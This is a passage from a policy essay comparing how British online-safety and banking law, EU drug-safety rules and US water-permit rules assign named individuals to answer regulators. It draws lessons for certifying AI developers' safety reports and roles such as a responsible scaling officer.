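The experiments mainly compared signing at the top of a form with signing at the bottom, so the failed replication shows only that a regulator shouldn't expect much from moving the signature line. It doesn't show that signatures are useless, though critics of executive certification sometimes cite the affair as proof that they are. The experiments also involved ordinary people filling in forms about themselves, whereas a chief executive signs for thousands of employees.

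### From audited accounts to AI safety

Executives who certify accounts have help that an AI executive would lack. Detailed accounting standards define what counts as revenue or a debt, and an outside auditor checks the annual figures against contracts and bank records. False accounts also tend to be exposed eventually, because a company cannot pay its bills with invented profits. AI developers have no comparable standards for how thorough a safety test must be or how much risk may remain afterwards. A false claim that a safeguard is adequate might go undetected for years because nobody has attacked the safeguard. An officer certifying compliance under SB 1047 would have had to make this kind of claim about adequacy.

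The financial evidence is therefore more relevant to the factual parts of an answer, such as a count of escaped agents, than to an assessment of the company's safeguards.

Hirtle's study gives some reason to expect more from signatures in AI, since bankers' oaths seemed to matter most where outsiders found the business hard to understand, and AI developers are at least as opaque as banks. But investors could believe bankers partly because auditors and bank supervisors might catch them lying. An AI regulator with few technical staff would be less likely to catch a lie.

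The duty to vouch for the company's reporting system is easier to apply to AI, because it does not require an agreed standard of safety. A chief executive could certify that every team and contractor must report an escaped agent, that the reports reach her within a set time, and that someone has tested whether this works. The June order let executives either swear or explain why they could not, which would suit AI too, since honest developers will often have gaps in their knowledge.

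From the start, financial regulators also required the signature of the finance chief, who normally understands the accounts better than the chief executive. HealthSouth's finance chief, Weston Smith, testified that he first balked at signing in August 2002 but gave in after talking to Scrushy. He went to the prosecutors the following March. Having to sign did not stop the false report, but it helped turn him into a witness. An AI company's chief risk officer could provide a similar second signature, though the post has no settled duties or qualifications, and some companies do not have one.

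## Named senior managers in British online safety and banking law

British law settles which executive answers to a regulator in two ways. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its response to a particular demand for information. In banking, the regulators approve senior managers before they start work, and each manager is personally required to be open with them while they hold the job.

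### How a company names a manager

Section 103 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom use an information notice to require a company to name an individual in its response. The company must consider this person a senior manager, and it must be reasonable to expect that she can make the company comply with the notice. The rule applies only to providers of services the Act regulates, mainly social networks, search engines and pornography sites. It therefore covers an AI developer only if one of its products is a regulated service, as a chatbot that searches the web may be.

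The Act defines a senior manager as someone who plays a significant role in deciding how the company manages or organizes its "relevant activities", or in actually managing or organizing them. Relevant activities are those that relate to complying with the Act for the service in question. A chief executive would usually meet this definition, and so would a head of trust and safety who runs the compliance team. An engineer who designed a recommendation algorithm probably would not, even if Ofcom's questions were all about that algorithm. Ofcom's guidance instead describes the manager as someone with a significant role in the activities that the notice is about, which might include the engineer. But the guidance is not binding, and a court would apply the words of the Act.

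The definition concerns the manager's authority. She does not have to know the facts, sign the answer or swear to it. The company chooses her without Ofcom's approval, but it must choose one individual rather than a committee.

Ofcom learns which manager the company has named only when the company's answer arrives. The notice must tell the company to inform the manager and explain what could happen to her. Ofcom normally asks for evidence that she has received the notice and acknowledged being named. A sensible company would choose her on the day the notice arrives, because she will be judged on what she did while her colleagues were preparing the answer.

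### From the company's offence to the manager's

The named manager can be guilty under section 110 only if the company has committed one of four offences under section 109.

| The company's offence | State of mind required | Maximum penalty for the named manager |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to comply with a requirement of the notice | None | Fine |
| Giving information that is false in a material respect | Knowing or reckless | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
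| Giving information encrypted so that Ofcom cannot understand it | Intent to stop Ofcom understanding it | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| Suppressing, destroying or altering the information | Intent to keep it, or its original form, from Ofcom | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

In each case the manager commits her own offence if she "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent the company's. Suppose the developer in the invented case had told Ofcom, in reply to a notice, that its model helped testers break into computers 14 times, when the true number was 19. A court would first ask whether the company knew the figure was false or was reckless about it. If the head of evaluations forgot the outside contractor, she was careless, and neither the company nor the named manager has committed the false-information offence. If she left out the five break-ins on purpose, the company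 is guilty, provided the law treats her knowledge as the company's.

The court would then look at what the named manager did. The Act does not list reasonable steps, but in this case they would surely include asking every team and contractor to search, having a second person check the total, and requiring the compilers to record what they could not find. A manager who only read the final letter would risk conviction, even if she believed every word. Guy Campbell's ignorance of the inspection videos protected him at Davis-Besse, but under section 110 it might have helped to convict him, because the prosecution does not have to prove that the manager knew the answer was false.

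If the law did not attribute a junior employee's lie to the company, however, both the company and the manager would be innocent.

A manager charged over the company's failure to comply with the notice can defend herself by showing that she had been a senior manager for too short a time to do anything about it. For the other offences, she can show that she was not a senior manager when the act took place. She can also defend herself against any of the charges by showing that she did not know the company had named her. Once she produces enough evidence to raise a defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The company has its own defence if it could not reasonably have answered in time and has since done everything reasonable to comply.

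A less obvious protection may matter more. If Ofcom has already penalised the company for a failure or a falsehood, it cannot prosecute the named manager for failing to prevent it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and imposing a fine is quicker and easier than winning a conviction. A company that settles and pays therefore also protects its manager from prosecution over that failure. Parliament may have wanted to avoid punishing one failure twice, but the company and the manager are separate legal persons, and the manager was named so that she could be punished personally.

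The penalties are also oddly matched. An employee who knowingly lies to Ofcom in a compulsory interview faces only a fine, but a manager who has not lied can go to prison for failing to prevent a false written answer. But the Act encourages people to be candid about the underlying facts. Prosecutors generally cannot use what someone was compelled to tell Ofcom against that person in a criminal trial, unless the person is charged with giving false information or gives inconsistent evidence. A company can still be fined based on its own answers.

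### When Ofcom asks for a name

Ofcom decides case by case whether requiring a company to name a senior manager is necessary and proportionate. It considers how well the company has complied and cooperated in the past, including with earlier requests for information, and the burden on the company and the manager. Companies with a poor record of compliance or cooperation are therefore the most likely to have to name someone. Ofcom expects the named manager to make sure the answer is complete, accurate, in the right format and on time.

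Ofcom does not usually expect to publish the manager's name when it takes enforcement action against the company, though a prosecution would normally make the name public. The offences have been in force since January 2024, and there is no public record of Ofcom prosecuting a named manager. Ofcom also does not appear to have published how often it asks companies to name a manager, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses the power regularly and gets better answers as a result, or hardly uses it at all.

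### Wrong answers from TikTok and OnlyFans

Ofcom issued its two best-known fines for inaccurate answers under earlier rules for video-sharing platforms, and those rules had no procedure for naming a manager. In 2023 Ofcom asked TikTok how many people used its parental controls, for a report on how platforms protect children. TikTok answered in September, told Ofcom in December that the figures were wrong, and did not supply accurate ones until the following March. Ofcom had to leave the figures out of its report. In July 2024 it fined TikTok £1.875 million, citing weak internal data checks and the company's slowness in admitting the mistake.

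The OnlyFans case is closer to the problems AI developers have. OnlyFans used an outside supplier's software to estimate users' ages from their faces, and anyone who looked younger than a set age had to prove their age in another way. Its owner, Fenix International, told Ofcom that the set age was 23. In January 2024 the supplier told Fenix that it had been 20 all along. Fenix corrected its answer later that month, and in March 2025 Ofcom fined it £1.05 million.

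Ofcom treated both as failures to give accurate information and did not accuse anyone of lying. Under the present Act, such careless errors would not amount to the false-information offence, and the fines would have ruled out prosecuting a manager anyway. Naming a manager might still have helped prevent the errors. A manager at Fenix who knew she would have to show what steps she had taken would have had good reason to ask the supplier to confirm the setting in writing. A chief risk officer would have the same reason to ask a contractor for its test logs.

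### 4chan and companies outside the country

The message board 4chan ignored two formal demands for information from Ofcom in 2025. The first, in April, was for the record of its risk assessment for illegal content, and the second, in June, was about the company's worldwide revenue. In October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, so the most 4chan could owe for not answering was £26,000. This was the first fine under the Online Safety Act. In March 2026 Ofcom added much larger fines for other breaches, including the lack of checks on users' ages.

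By then 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, had sued Ofcom. In August 2025 they asked a federal court in Washington to declare that Ofcom could not enforce its demands in the United States. They argued that the demands violated their constitutional rights, including free speech, and that Ofcom had not served the demands through the proper channels between governments. Ofcom replied that American courts have no jurisdiction over it because it is a public body of a foreign state.

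Section 103 is almost useless against a company like 4chan. The named manager is whoever the company names in its response, so a company that does not respond has no named manager, and section 110 applies to nobody. Failing to name someone is a further breach, but Ofcom can punish it only by fining a company that already refuses to pay. Even if 4chan had named someone, that person could have stayed in America. The extradition treaty between Britain and the United States covers only offences that carry at least a year in prison in both countries, and a manager whose company fails to answer faces only a fine.

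Large AI developers have more to lose, because several have offices, staff and paying customers in Britain, and their executives travel. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, when his plane landed near Paris. The preliminary charges against him included refusing to give the authorities information they had requested. But the British Act does not require the named manager to live in Britain, so a developer that wanted to protect its managers could name one who lives in California, as long as she has a significant role in compliance.

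### The argument over criminal liability

Parliament argued for two years about how far managers' liability should go. In December 2021 a joint committee of both houses proposed that large companies designate a senior "safety controller", who would commit an offence if the company repeatedly and systematically failed to protect users. The government wanted to limit criminal liability to information failures, though it agreed to bring those offences into force within months of the Act's passage instead of after two years. In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative MPs threatened to rebel, and the government added an offence for ignoring Ofcom's decisions about children's safety.

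The rebels and children's charities argued that the threat of prison would deter any manager, whereas a rich company treats a fine as a cost of doing business. Technology companies replied that the threat would drive investment and skilled staff out of Britain. Campaigners for free expression feared that managers would remove lawful posts to be safe.

The free-expression objection is much stronger for safety duties than for information duties. A manager who fears prosecution over a false answer protects herself by checking it, and deleting users' posts would not help her. She might send Ofcom more private data than it needs, but that is easier to correct than deleting too many posts. She can also tell more easily what the law expects of her, because whether an answer was true is a narrower question than whether a company did enough to protect children.

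A harder objection is that a government can coerce a company by threatening its local staff. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition app that advised people how to vote, after officials threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. The episode suggests that personal threats work, which is also a good reason to limit them to narrow offences that an independent court will try. Section 110 mostly meets that condition. It offers less protection against a company naming a manager it would not mind losing, because Ofcom has no power to reject the company's choice or to find out whether the manager could have made colleagues cooperate.

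### The Senior Managers Regime

Banking regulators settle a senior manager's powers before anything goes wrong. After the financial crisis of 2008, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped blame because responsibility for decisions was spread so widely. In response, the Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016. A bank needs the regulators' approval to appoint a chief executive, finance chief or head of compliance, among others. The bank must also give the regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and keep a map showing how those responsibilities fit together.

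If a bank breaks a rule, the regulators can look up which manager was responsible for the area where the breach happened. They can punish that manager if they prove that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally required managers to prove they had taken such steps, but dropped that requirement before the regime began.

A case at the bank TSB gives some idea of what reasonable steps are. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had relied on the supplier's written assurance that it was ready, although this mostly expressed confidence about unfinished work. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined him £81,620 for not questioning the assurance closely enough. The case is relevant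 to an accountable officer who collects sub-certifications from her colleagues, because the regulator did not accept someone else's signature as a substitute for Abarca's own checks.

Senior managers also have duties towards regulators, which the Upper Tribunal's decision in *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) sets out. They must act with integrity and be open and cooperative with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices behaviour in the financial industry, and with other regulators. They must also "disclose appropriately" any information that the regulators would reasonably expect to be told, even if nobody has asked for it.

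The standard for disclosure is objective. The regulators consider, among other things, whether the manager took reasonable care over the information, whether she should have realized that it would matter to them, and whether it concerned her. The Upper Tribunal observed that a manager could break the rules on openness and disclosure just by failing to take reasonable care, whereas a lack of integrity requires something worse. A bank executive can therefore lose her career over a careless answer that would not be a false-information offence under the Online Safety Act, although the penalties for breaking these rules are fines and bans, not prison.

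### Barclays' letter about its chief executive

In July 2019 American authorities arrested the financier Jeffrey Epstein for sex trafficking, and newspapers reported his connections with Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. They had met around 2000, when Staley ran the private bank at JPMorgan and Epstein was a client. The FCA's case was entirely about what Barclays told the regulator, and it never accused Staley of taking part in Epstein's crimes or knowing about them.

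On 15 August Jonathan Davidson, the FCA director who supervised Barclays, telephoned the bank's chairman, Nigel Higgins, and asked for a written assurance that the board had informed itself about any association between Epstein and Staley or the bank. Davidson made the request informally, without using the FCA's legal power to demand information, so Barclays could have declined without breaching a formal notice, but its senior managers still had a duty to be open with the FCA.

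According to the FCA's case, Staley was going to write a letter for Barclays to forward. After discussions that included Staley's own lawyer, the bank decided to reply itself. An earlier procedural ruling by the Upper Tribunal, *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2024), records Staley's written case that the general counsel, Robert Hoyt, was responsible for the drafting and that Higgins approved the letter. On 4 October Higgins read a draft to Davidson by telephone. Someone then seems to have added that the relationship was not close, and Davidson could not later say whether he had asked for those words. A colleague asked Staley to confirm that the near-final text was fair and accurate, and he replied that he was comfortable with it. Higgins sent the letter on 8 October.

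Staley supplied the facts for the answer and approved its wording. The FCA held him liable, although he did not receive the inquiry, draft the answer or send it.

#### What was misleading

The letter stated that Staley had confirmed he "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein, and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". Staley's emails contradicted both statements. In them he described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). He visited Epstein's island for lunch in April 2015, and discussed his possible appointment with Epstein while Barclays was considering him. They exchanged emails until 25 October 2015 and spoke by telephone on about 29 October, the day after Barclays announced the appointment. Staley started work on 1 December. They also exchanged messages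 through his daughter until February 2017.

Staley argued that he and Epstein had been close only professionally, and that by "contact" he had meant meeting in person. The Upper Tribunal rejected the distinction between professional and personal closeness as fallacious, because people who trust each other with confidential information are close even if they met through work. Under cross-examination, Staley accepted that he "misspoke" about the relationship and that contact includes emails and telephone calls.

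His better argument was that Barclays had understood the FCA to be asking only whether he knew about or took part in Epstein's crimes, and that the letter answered this truthfully. He also pointed out that Higgins and Hoyt already knew he had been fairly close to Epstein professionally, so he had no reason to think he was deceiving anyone. The Upper Tribunal criticized the FCA for keeping such poor records of the two calls that it was hard to establish what Davidson had asked. A written notice stating what the FCA wanted and why would have prevented much of this dispute.

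#### The ruling

The FCA at first accepted what the letter said and decided to do nothing more. In November 2019 JPMorgan told it about documents that had emerged in American investigations, and the FCA used its legal powers to obtain the original emails from JPMorgan, which had nothing to hide about Staley's new job. Barclays had answered the FCA's earlier informal question with a misleading summary. The FCA opened an investigation that December, and Staley left Barclays in the autumn of 2021, after seeing the FCA's preliminary conclusions.

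In 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in finance. It accused him of recklessness, so it had to show that he was aware of a risk that the letter would mislead the FCA and that taking this risk was unreasonable. His lawyers conceded that if he was aware of the risk, he should not have taken it. The case therefore depended on what he knew, as David Geisen's had after Davis-Besse.

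The tribunal heard the evidence afresh and ruled against Staley on 26 June 2025. It found that he knew the statements were inaccurate when he approved them, according to *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025), a summary by Fountain Court Chambers, where two of the FCA's lawyers are barristers. It also found that he had a clear motive for playing down the friendship and no reason at the time to expect the emails to emerge. The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025) quoted the judge calling his conduct a "serious failure of judgment".

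The tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine to £1.1 million, because Barclays had since decided to withhold shares that Staley might otherwise have received. He did not appeal. The deadline for seeking permission passed on 10 July 2025, and the FCA issued its final notice on 23 July. The fine was his second for his conduct as chief executive of Barclays, after one of £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter.

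#### When the question is about the chief executive

Staley had both first-hand knowledge of the facts and authority over the company, which are usually hard to find in one person. This combination made the answer worse because he also had the strongest motive to slant it. The general counsel who worked on the letter was a member of Staley's own management team. Higgins, the chairman, was not Staley's subordinate and was a sensible choice of signatory, but he had little information except what Staley told him.

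Barclays' financial crime team searched the bank's records for any dealings with Epstein, but the letter's account of the friendship refers only to conversations with Staley. Higgins could have asked Staley for his correspondence with Epstein, or for a dated list of their contacts in 2015, which would have been much harder to fudge than a general description. If Staley had refused, Higgins could have told the FCA. The letter did identify Staley as the source of the claim that the two men were not close, but it gave the date of their last contact as fact, without warning the FCA that nobody had checked it.

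A regulator could easily put an AI company in the same position, for example by asking whether the chief executive overruled staff who wanted to delay a model. She would have to give her account, but she should not approve the company's answer. An independent director could collect the messages and meeting notes, speak to the staff without her, and sign the company's answer based on that evidence. The chief executive could sign her own account and send it to the regulator separately. Barclays originally planned to forward a letter from Staley. That plan was better than what replaced it in one respect, because the FCA would have known that it had only Staley's word.

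## Specialists who may answer: drug safety and water pollution permits

The British rules call for a manager with enough power to make colleagues cooperate, while European drug law calls for a specialist. Every company that holds a licence to sell a medicine in the EU must have a *qualified person for pharmacovigilance*, who oversees how the company collects and assesses reports of side effects. American water pollution law requires a senior officer to sign the permit application, but allows a plant manager or the company's head of environmental matters to sign later reports.

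### The qualified person for pharmacovigilance

A trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a side effect that harms one person in 20,000, so companies have to keep collecting reports for as long as they sell the drug. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the company must have a drug safety specialist "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. She is responsible for setting up and maintaining the whole monitoring system. She must live and work in the EU, and the company must give regulators her name and contact details. She does not have to be an employee, and small companies often hire a specialist from a consultancy.

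She does not have to be a doctor either. Regulation 520/2012, which fills in the directive's details, requires her to have adequate theoretical and practical knowledge of drug safety monitoring. If she has no medical training, someone who has it must assist her, and the company must document that help. Her CV goes into the *system master file*, a description of the company's monitoring system that the company must give regulators within seven days of a request. The company must also record in the file who takes over when she is away.

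That backup is necessary because regulators can call at any hour. DCVMN (2019), a network of vaccine manufacturers in developing countries, teaches its members that the specialist is the single point of contact for authorities "on a 24-hour basis" and the contact for inspections. New York's RAISE Act also requires a named contact, but that person could be a junior employee who knows nothing about safety.

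The regulation requires the company to give the specialist enough authority to influence its monitoring work. According to SPOT's *Responsible person for pharmacovigilance system*, a Slovenian government summary of the rules, she must have access to the master file and enough power to ensure that it is accurate. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug safety monitoring across the EU, advises in its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* that the company should make sure she receives safety information from clinical trials and contractors, and should tell her early if it plans to buy another company's product. In the invented case of the 14 reported break-ins, a right like this would have entitled the head of evaluations to the contractor's results.

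Her access to senior management is weaker. An organization chart must show her position, but the rules do not fix her rank or entitle her to speak to the board. EU privacy law also requires a specialist, the data protection officer, but she reports directly to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss or penalize her for doing her job.

Until 2012 the directive made the drug safety specialist responsible for ensuring that regulators' requests for more information about a drug's benefits and risks were "answered fully and promptly". The amended directive no longer lists this task, but the EMA's guide still assigns it to her. She is more like a contact point who also supervises the people who compile the answers, and she does not have to write or sign every answer herself. Combining these roles is sensible because the person who receives the question then knows whether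 the company can answer it.

The company remains liable. In *Roche Registration Ltd, R (On the Application Of) v Secretary of State*, the High Court judge Carr (2014) set out the EU's penalty rules for medicines licensed centrally for the whole Union. The EMA addresses its demands to the company and must give it at least four weeks to reply. The European Commission can fine the company up to 0.5 per cent of its annual EU turnover for intentionally or negligently giving an incorrect or misleading answer, and up to 5 per cent for failing in its monitoring duties.

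A company with an EU turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of €50 million for a misleading answer and €500 million for the failure it might want to hide. The incentive to mislead is weaker than this gap suggests, because the Commission takes obstruction into account when it sets the larger fine. The EU AI Act is still better designed, because it sets the same maximum of 3 per cent for the misleading answer and the underlying failure. National law can go further than fining companies. Britain made breaches of the monitoring duties a crime, although EU law did not require it to.

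### Roche's 80,000 unassessed reports

In early 2012 inspectors from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, made a routine visit to the British headquarters of the Swiss drug company Roche and reported three critical findings, the most serious grade. In June the EMA announced that Roche had identified some 80,000 reports from an American patient support programme that nobody had checked for possible side effects. Of these, 15,161 were reports of deaths.

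Many of the drugs in question treated cancer, so patients could have died of their disease, and the EMA had no evidence at the time that the failure had harmed anyone. But companies assess these reports to find out whether the disease or the drug was responsible, and Roche had not done so. The reports had never reached the company's global safety database, according to *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions* (Wise, 2012).

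The programme, Access Solutions, helped American doctors and patients with insurance and funding for drugs made by Genentech, a Roche subsidiary. Genentech used outside firms, including McKesson, to help run it. Someone handling an insurance question might well learn that the patient had died or fallen ill. The MHRA reported that both McKesson and Genentech had received reports of harm and had not passed them on.

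#### Whether the specialist's position mattered

Peter De Veene had been Roche's qualified person since June 2011, about seven months before the inspection, and deputy for three years before that. He was formally responsible for a system that should have caught these reports. Neither the court judgments nor the EMA's announcements accuse him of ignoring a warning or blame the failure on his rank. Most likely, nobody connected his system to an insurance helpline run partly by a contractor to an American subsidiary, because the helpline did not look like a source of safety information.

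A stronger title would not have helped him much with that, because he needed a list of every programme in the group whose staff talked to patients. Even after the inspection, the company had difficulty finding all the records. Between May and July 2013, when regulators had been pressing it for a year, Roche told the EMA that Genentech had discovered about 1.2 million more records from the same programme.

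Roche also argued that the licence holder could not have failed to report something that a contractor had told neither Genentech nor Roche. The MHRA pointed to official guidance under which the time limit for reporting started when anyone at the company or its contractors learned of the side effect. Carr thought the point arguable and left it to the Commission. Monckton Chambers' *Medicines Regulator’s Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal* explains that the Court of Appeal did not settle it either. AI developers also use contractors to run tests, so an AI law should state whether a developer is responsible for what its contractors know.

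#### Frank answers and the threat of a fine

The EMA opened the first penalty case under these rules in October 2012. Between June 2012 and October 2013 it sent Roche four formal requests connected with the case, and Roche took four to nine weeks to answer each. Meanwhile, the MHRA arranged to inspect the company again and wrote to De Veene about the plan.

The second inspection took place in October and November 2013. The MHRA found that Roche had cooperated fully but had not been fully diligent in correcting its earlier failures, and sent its report to the EMA. Roche then sued, complaining that the inspectors had taken advantage of its openness without explaining how closely they were working with the agency seeking a fine.

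De Veene testified that if he had known, he would have been less deferential and would have consulted lawyers first. Nicholas Phillips, who managed Roche's inspections, said he would have had lawyers review the company's responses, trained staff before inspectors interviewed them, and claimed the right to silence where appropriate.

A drawback of letting specialists answer is that they tend to treat regulators as colleagues in the same field. A company that fears a fine therefore has good reason to put a lawyer between them. But the evidence from Roche is weaker than its witnesses suggested. The inspectors had said at the opening meeting that their findings would or might be used in the penalty case. Phillips wrote this down, and neither man asked for a delay. Carr also noted that Roche did not identify any disclosure it would otherwise have withheld.

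She dismissed the claim in July 2014, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2015. Sales (2015), in *Roche Registration Ltd, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State for Health*, wrote that it strained credulity that such experienced people did not know the rules. De Veene and Phillips had been candid while a penalty case was already open, so specialists can evidently answer frankly when their employer is under some threat, although neither of them personally faced a fine.

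#### How the case ended

The EMA sent its findings to the European Commission in April 2014. The Commission returned the file for more investigation in July 2015 and received an updated report a year later, according to the EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*. The case concerned 19 medicines. Roche accepted all the inspection findings in a written statement.

The Commission closed the case on 15 December 2017 (PharmTech, *Infringement Procedure Against Roche Closed by EU*, 2017), satisfied with the company's corrections, and imposed no fine. The fine could have been about US$685 million, judging by the headline of European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*.

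The MHRA had decided in July 2012 not to refer its findings for criminal investigation, and De Veene still held his post when the Court of Appeal ruled. The specialist therefore did not become a scapegoat, which is a point in favour of keeping liability with the company. But Roche also paid nothing, although the case lasted more than five years. It probably improved its system, because inspectors kept coming back and the investigation stayed open. Since the case ended without a fine, it is much harder to tell from it whether the threat of a fine makes other companies listen to their specialists.

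### Who may sign under a water pollution permit

In the United States, a factory needs a permit to discharge pollutants into a river. The permit sets limits and requires the company to test its wastewater and report the results, usually every month. Section 122.22 of the federal rules, *Signatories to permit applications and reports* (eCFR), determines who signs.

A *responsible corporate officer* must sign the application. This can be the president, secretary or treasurer, a vice-president in charge of a principal business function, or anyone else with a similar decision-making role in the company. A plant manager also qualifies if she meets three conditions. She must have authority to run the plant, including a duty to recommend major investments and to start measures that keep the plant in compliance with environmental law. She must be able to ensure that complete and accurate information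 is gathered for the application. The company must also have authorized her to sign, following its own procedures.

Until 2000, a manager could qualify if her plant had more than 250 employees, or annual sales or spending above $25 million in 1980 dollars. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced that size test with the conditions about authority. The change was an improvement, because the manager of a very large plant can still need head office to approve spending on basic repairs.

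A *duly authorized representative* can sign reports and any other information that the permitting authority requests. An officer who could have signed the permit application must authorize the representative in writing, and the company must send the authorization to the permitting authority. The authorization can name an individual or a position, but the representative must have overall responsibility for operating the plant or for the company's environmental matters. If that responsibility passes to somebody else, the company must file a new authorization before or with the first document the new person signs.

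The head of the environmental department can therefore sign, but the laboratory technician who tests the water cannot. In an AI company, the equivalent signatory would be the head of safety rather than an evaluator on her team. The NRC's guidance on authorized signatories, by contrast, sets no requirement about what they are responsible for.

The difference between applications and reports is reasonable too. In an application, the company asks for permission to operate, and it will have to spend money to stay within the limits. A monthly report mostly contains measurements, which the plant manager is close enough to check even if she could not approve a new treatment works.

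### Vouching for a system and an inquiry

Officers and representatives sign the same certification. The signatory states that she directed or supervised the document's preparation, under a system designed to ensure that "qualified personnel properly gather and evaluate the information". She also states that the information is true, accurate and complete to the best of her knowledge and belief, based on her inquiries with the people who manage the system or gathered the information. She acknowledges that she could be fined or imprisoned for a knowing violation.

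The original certification, from 1980, required signatories to say that they had personally examined the information and were familiar with it. Few vice-presidents could honestly say that about a table of chemical measurements, and the EPA changed the wording in 1984. Signatories now need less personal knowledge of the information but must do more to manage how it is gathered. They also certify that they asked the people responsible about it, so a signatory who asked no one has made a false statement even if every figure is correct.

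Guy Campbell's certification at Davis-Besse was similarly limited to his knowledge, but it contained no statement about an inquiry. Under the water rule's wording, he would have had to claim that he had questioned someone who managed the inspections or collected the results. He might have argued that reading a sheet of signatures was enough. The main weakness of the water rule's certification is that it does not specify how thorough the inquiry must be.

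#### The Morrell meat-packing plant

The John Morrell meat-packing plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, shows the other weakness. Its permit limited the ammonia in the wastewater it released into the Big Sioux River. In 1991 the plant began slaughtering many more hogs and could not stay within the limit.

Ron Greenwood, who ran the plant's wastewater treatment, and his assistant, Barry Milbauer, manipulated the tests. They released little water early in the week, when they took the official samples, and much more later. They also tested more often than the permit required and reported only the acceptable results. When neither worked, they made up the figures. The plant manager, Timothy Sinskey, signed the reports, which were false in every month but one from August 1991 to December 1992.

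A jury convicted Sinskey on 11 counts of exceeding the permit's limits and knowingly making the monitoring inaccurate. It also convicted the plant engineer, Wayne Kumm, on one count. Kumm had encouraged the scheme and discouraged other workers from complaining about it. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Sinskey* (1997), holding that prosecutors had to prove that the men knew what they were doing, but not that they knew it was illegal.

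The charges concerned the pollution and the rigged tests more than the signature, just as prosecutors in company accounting cases usually rely on fraud charges rather than certification charges. Filing a false report is also a separate crime under the Clean Water Act, punishable by up to two years in prison for a first offence. The Act's criminal penalties extend to "any responsible corporate officer", so a vice-president who lets a plant manager sign may still be liable.

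An honest manager in Sinskey's place could have asked Greenwood about the figures every month and still signed false reports, because Greenwood managed the system and was himself cheating. To find out, she would have had to speak to the workers who were complaining. The federal rules deal with selective testing more directly. If a company uses approved methods to test its wastewater more often than its permit requires, it must report the additional results. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule for safety tests, to stop a developer from running a test ten times and reporting only the best three results.

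### Heads of safety at AI companies

Some AI developers have created similar posts without being legally required to. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling catastrophic risks, provided for a *Responsible Scaling Officer*. This officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient for release. The officer also checked whether the company had allocated enough resources to carry out the policy, received employees' reports of breaches, and had to tell the board about serious ones.

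Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a committee of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviewed test results and safeguards and made recommendations. Management made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also assigned reviews to internal councils instead of one named officer. Developers revise these documents often (Anthropic issued three new versions between October 2024 and May 2025), so later versions may give safety staff more or less power.

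| | Drug safety specialist | Signatory of water reports | Anthropic's officer (2025 policy) | OpenAI's advisory group (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the role | EU law | Federal rule and a written authorization | Company policy | Company policy |
| Who the regulator can expect to find | A named person with a backup | A named person or position | Not specified | Not specified |
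| Power over the product or plant | Influence over monitoring, but no power to stop sales | Overall responsibility for the plant or for environmental matters | Joint decision on release | Recommendation on release |
| Part in answering a regulator | Contact point who ensures a full and prompt reply | Signs and certifies | None assigned | None assigned |

Anthropic's officer had more power over releases than European law gives a drug safety specialist, who can warn that a medicine is dangerous but cannot take it off the market. Jared Kaplan, who held the post in 2025, was also much more senior, as a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer. His power and seniority made him an accountable officer rather than a safety specialist.

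Kaplan's seniority would have helped him get records from other departments, but he also helped lead the research whose risks he was assessing. Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice would normally assign those two responsibilities to different people. The drug rules do not require complete independence. The specialist works for the company whose products she monitors, but she does not usually develop them.

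The drug specialist's position is also more secure because a company cannot abolish the post or leave it empty and still meet the conditions for selling medicines in the EU. The company must also give regulators the name of any replacement. An AI company that finds its head of safety inconvenient can rewrite the policy that created the job. It may have to publish the new version under laws such as SB 53, but no regulator has to approve the change.

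OpenAI's arrangement would need the most change to fit either model. A committee can weigh conflicting evidence better than one person, but it cannot take an urgent call at night. It also could not sign a report under the water rule, because the authorization must specify an individual or a position. OpenAI could authorize the committee's chair, but the chair would then need overall responsibility for safety, and in the 2025 framework the committee only gave advice.
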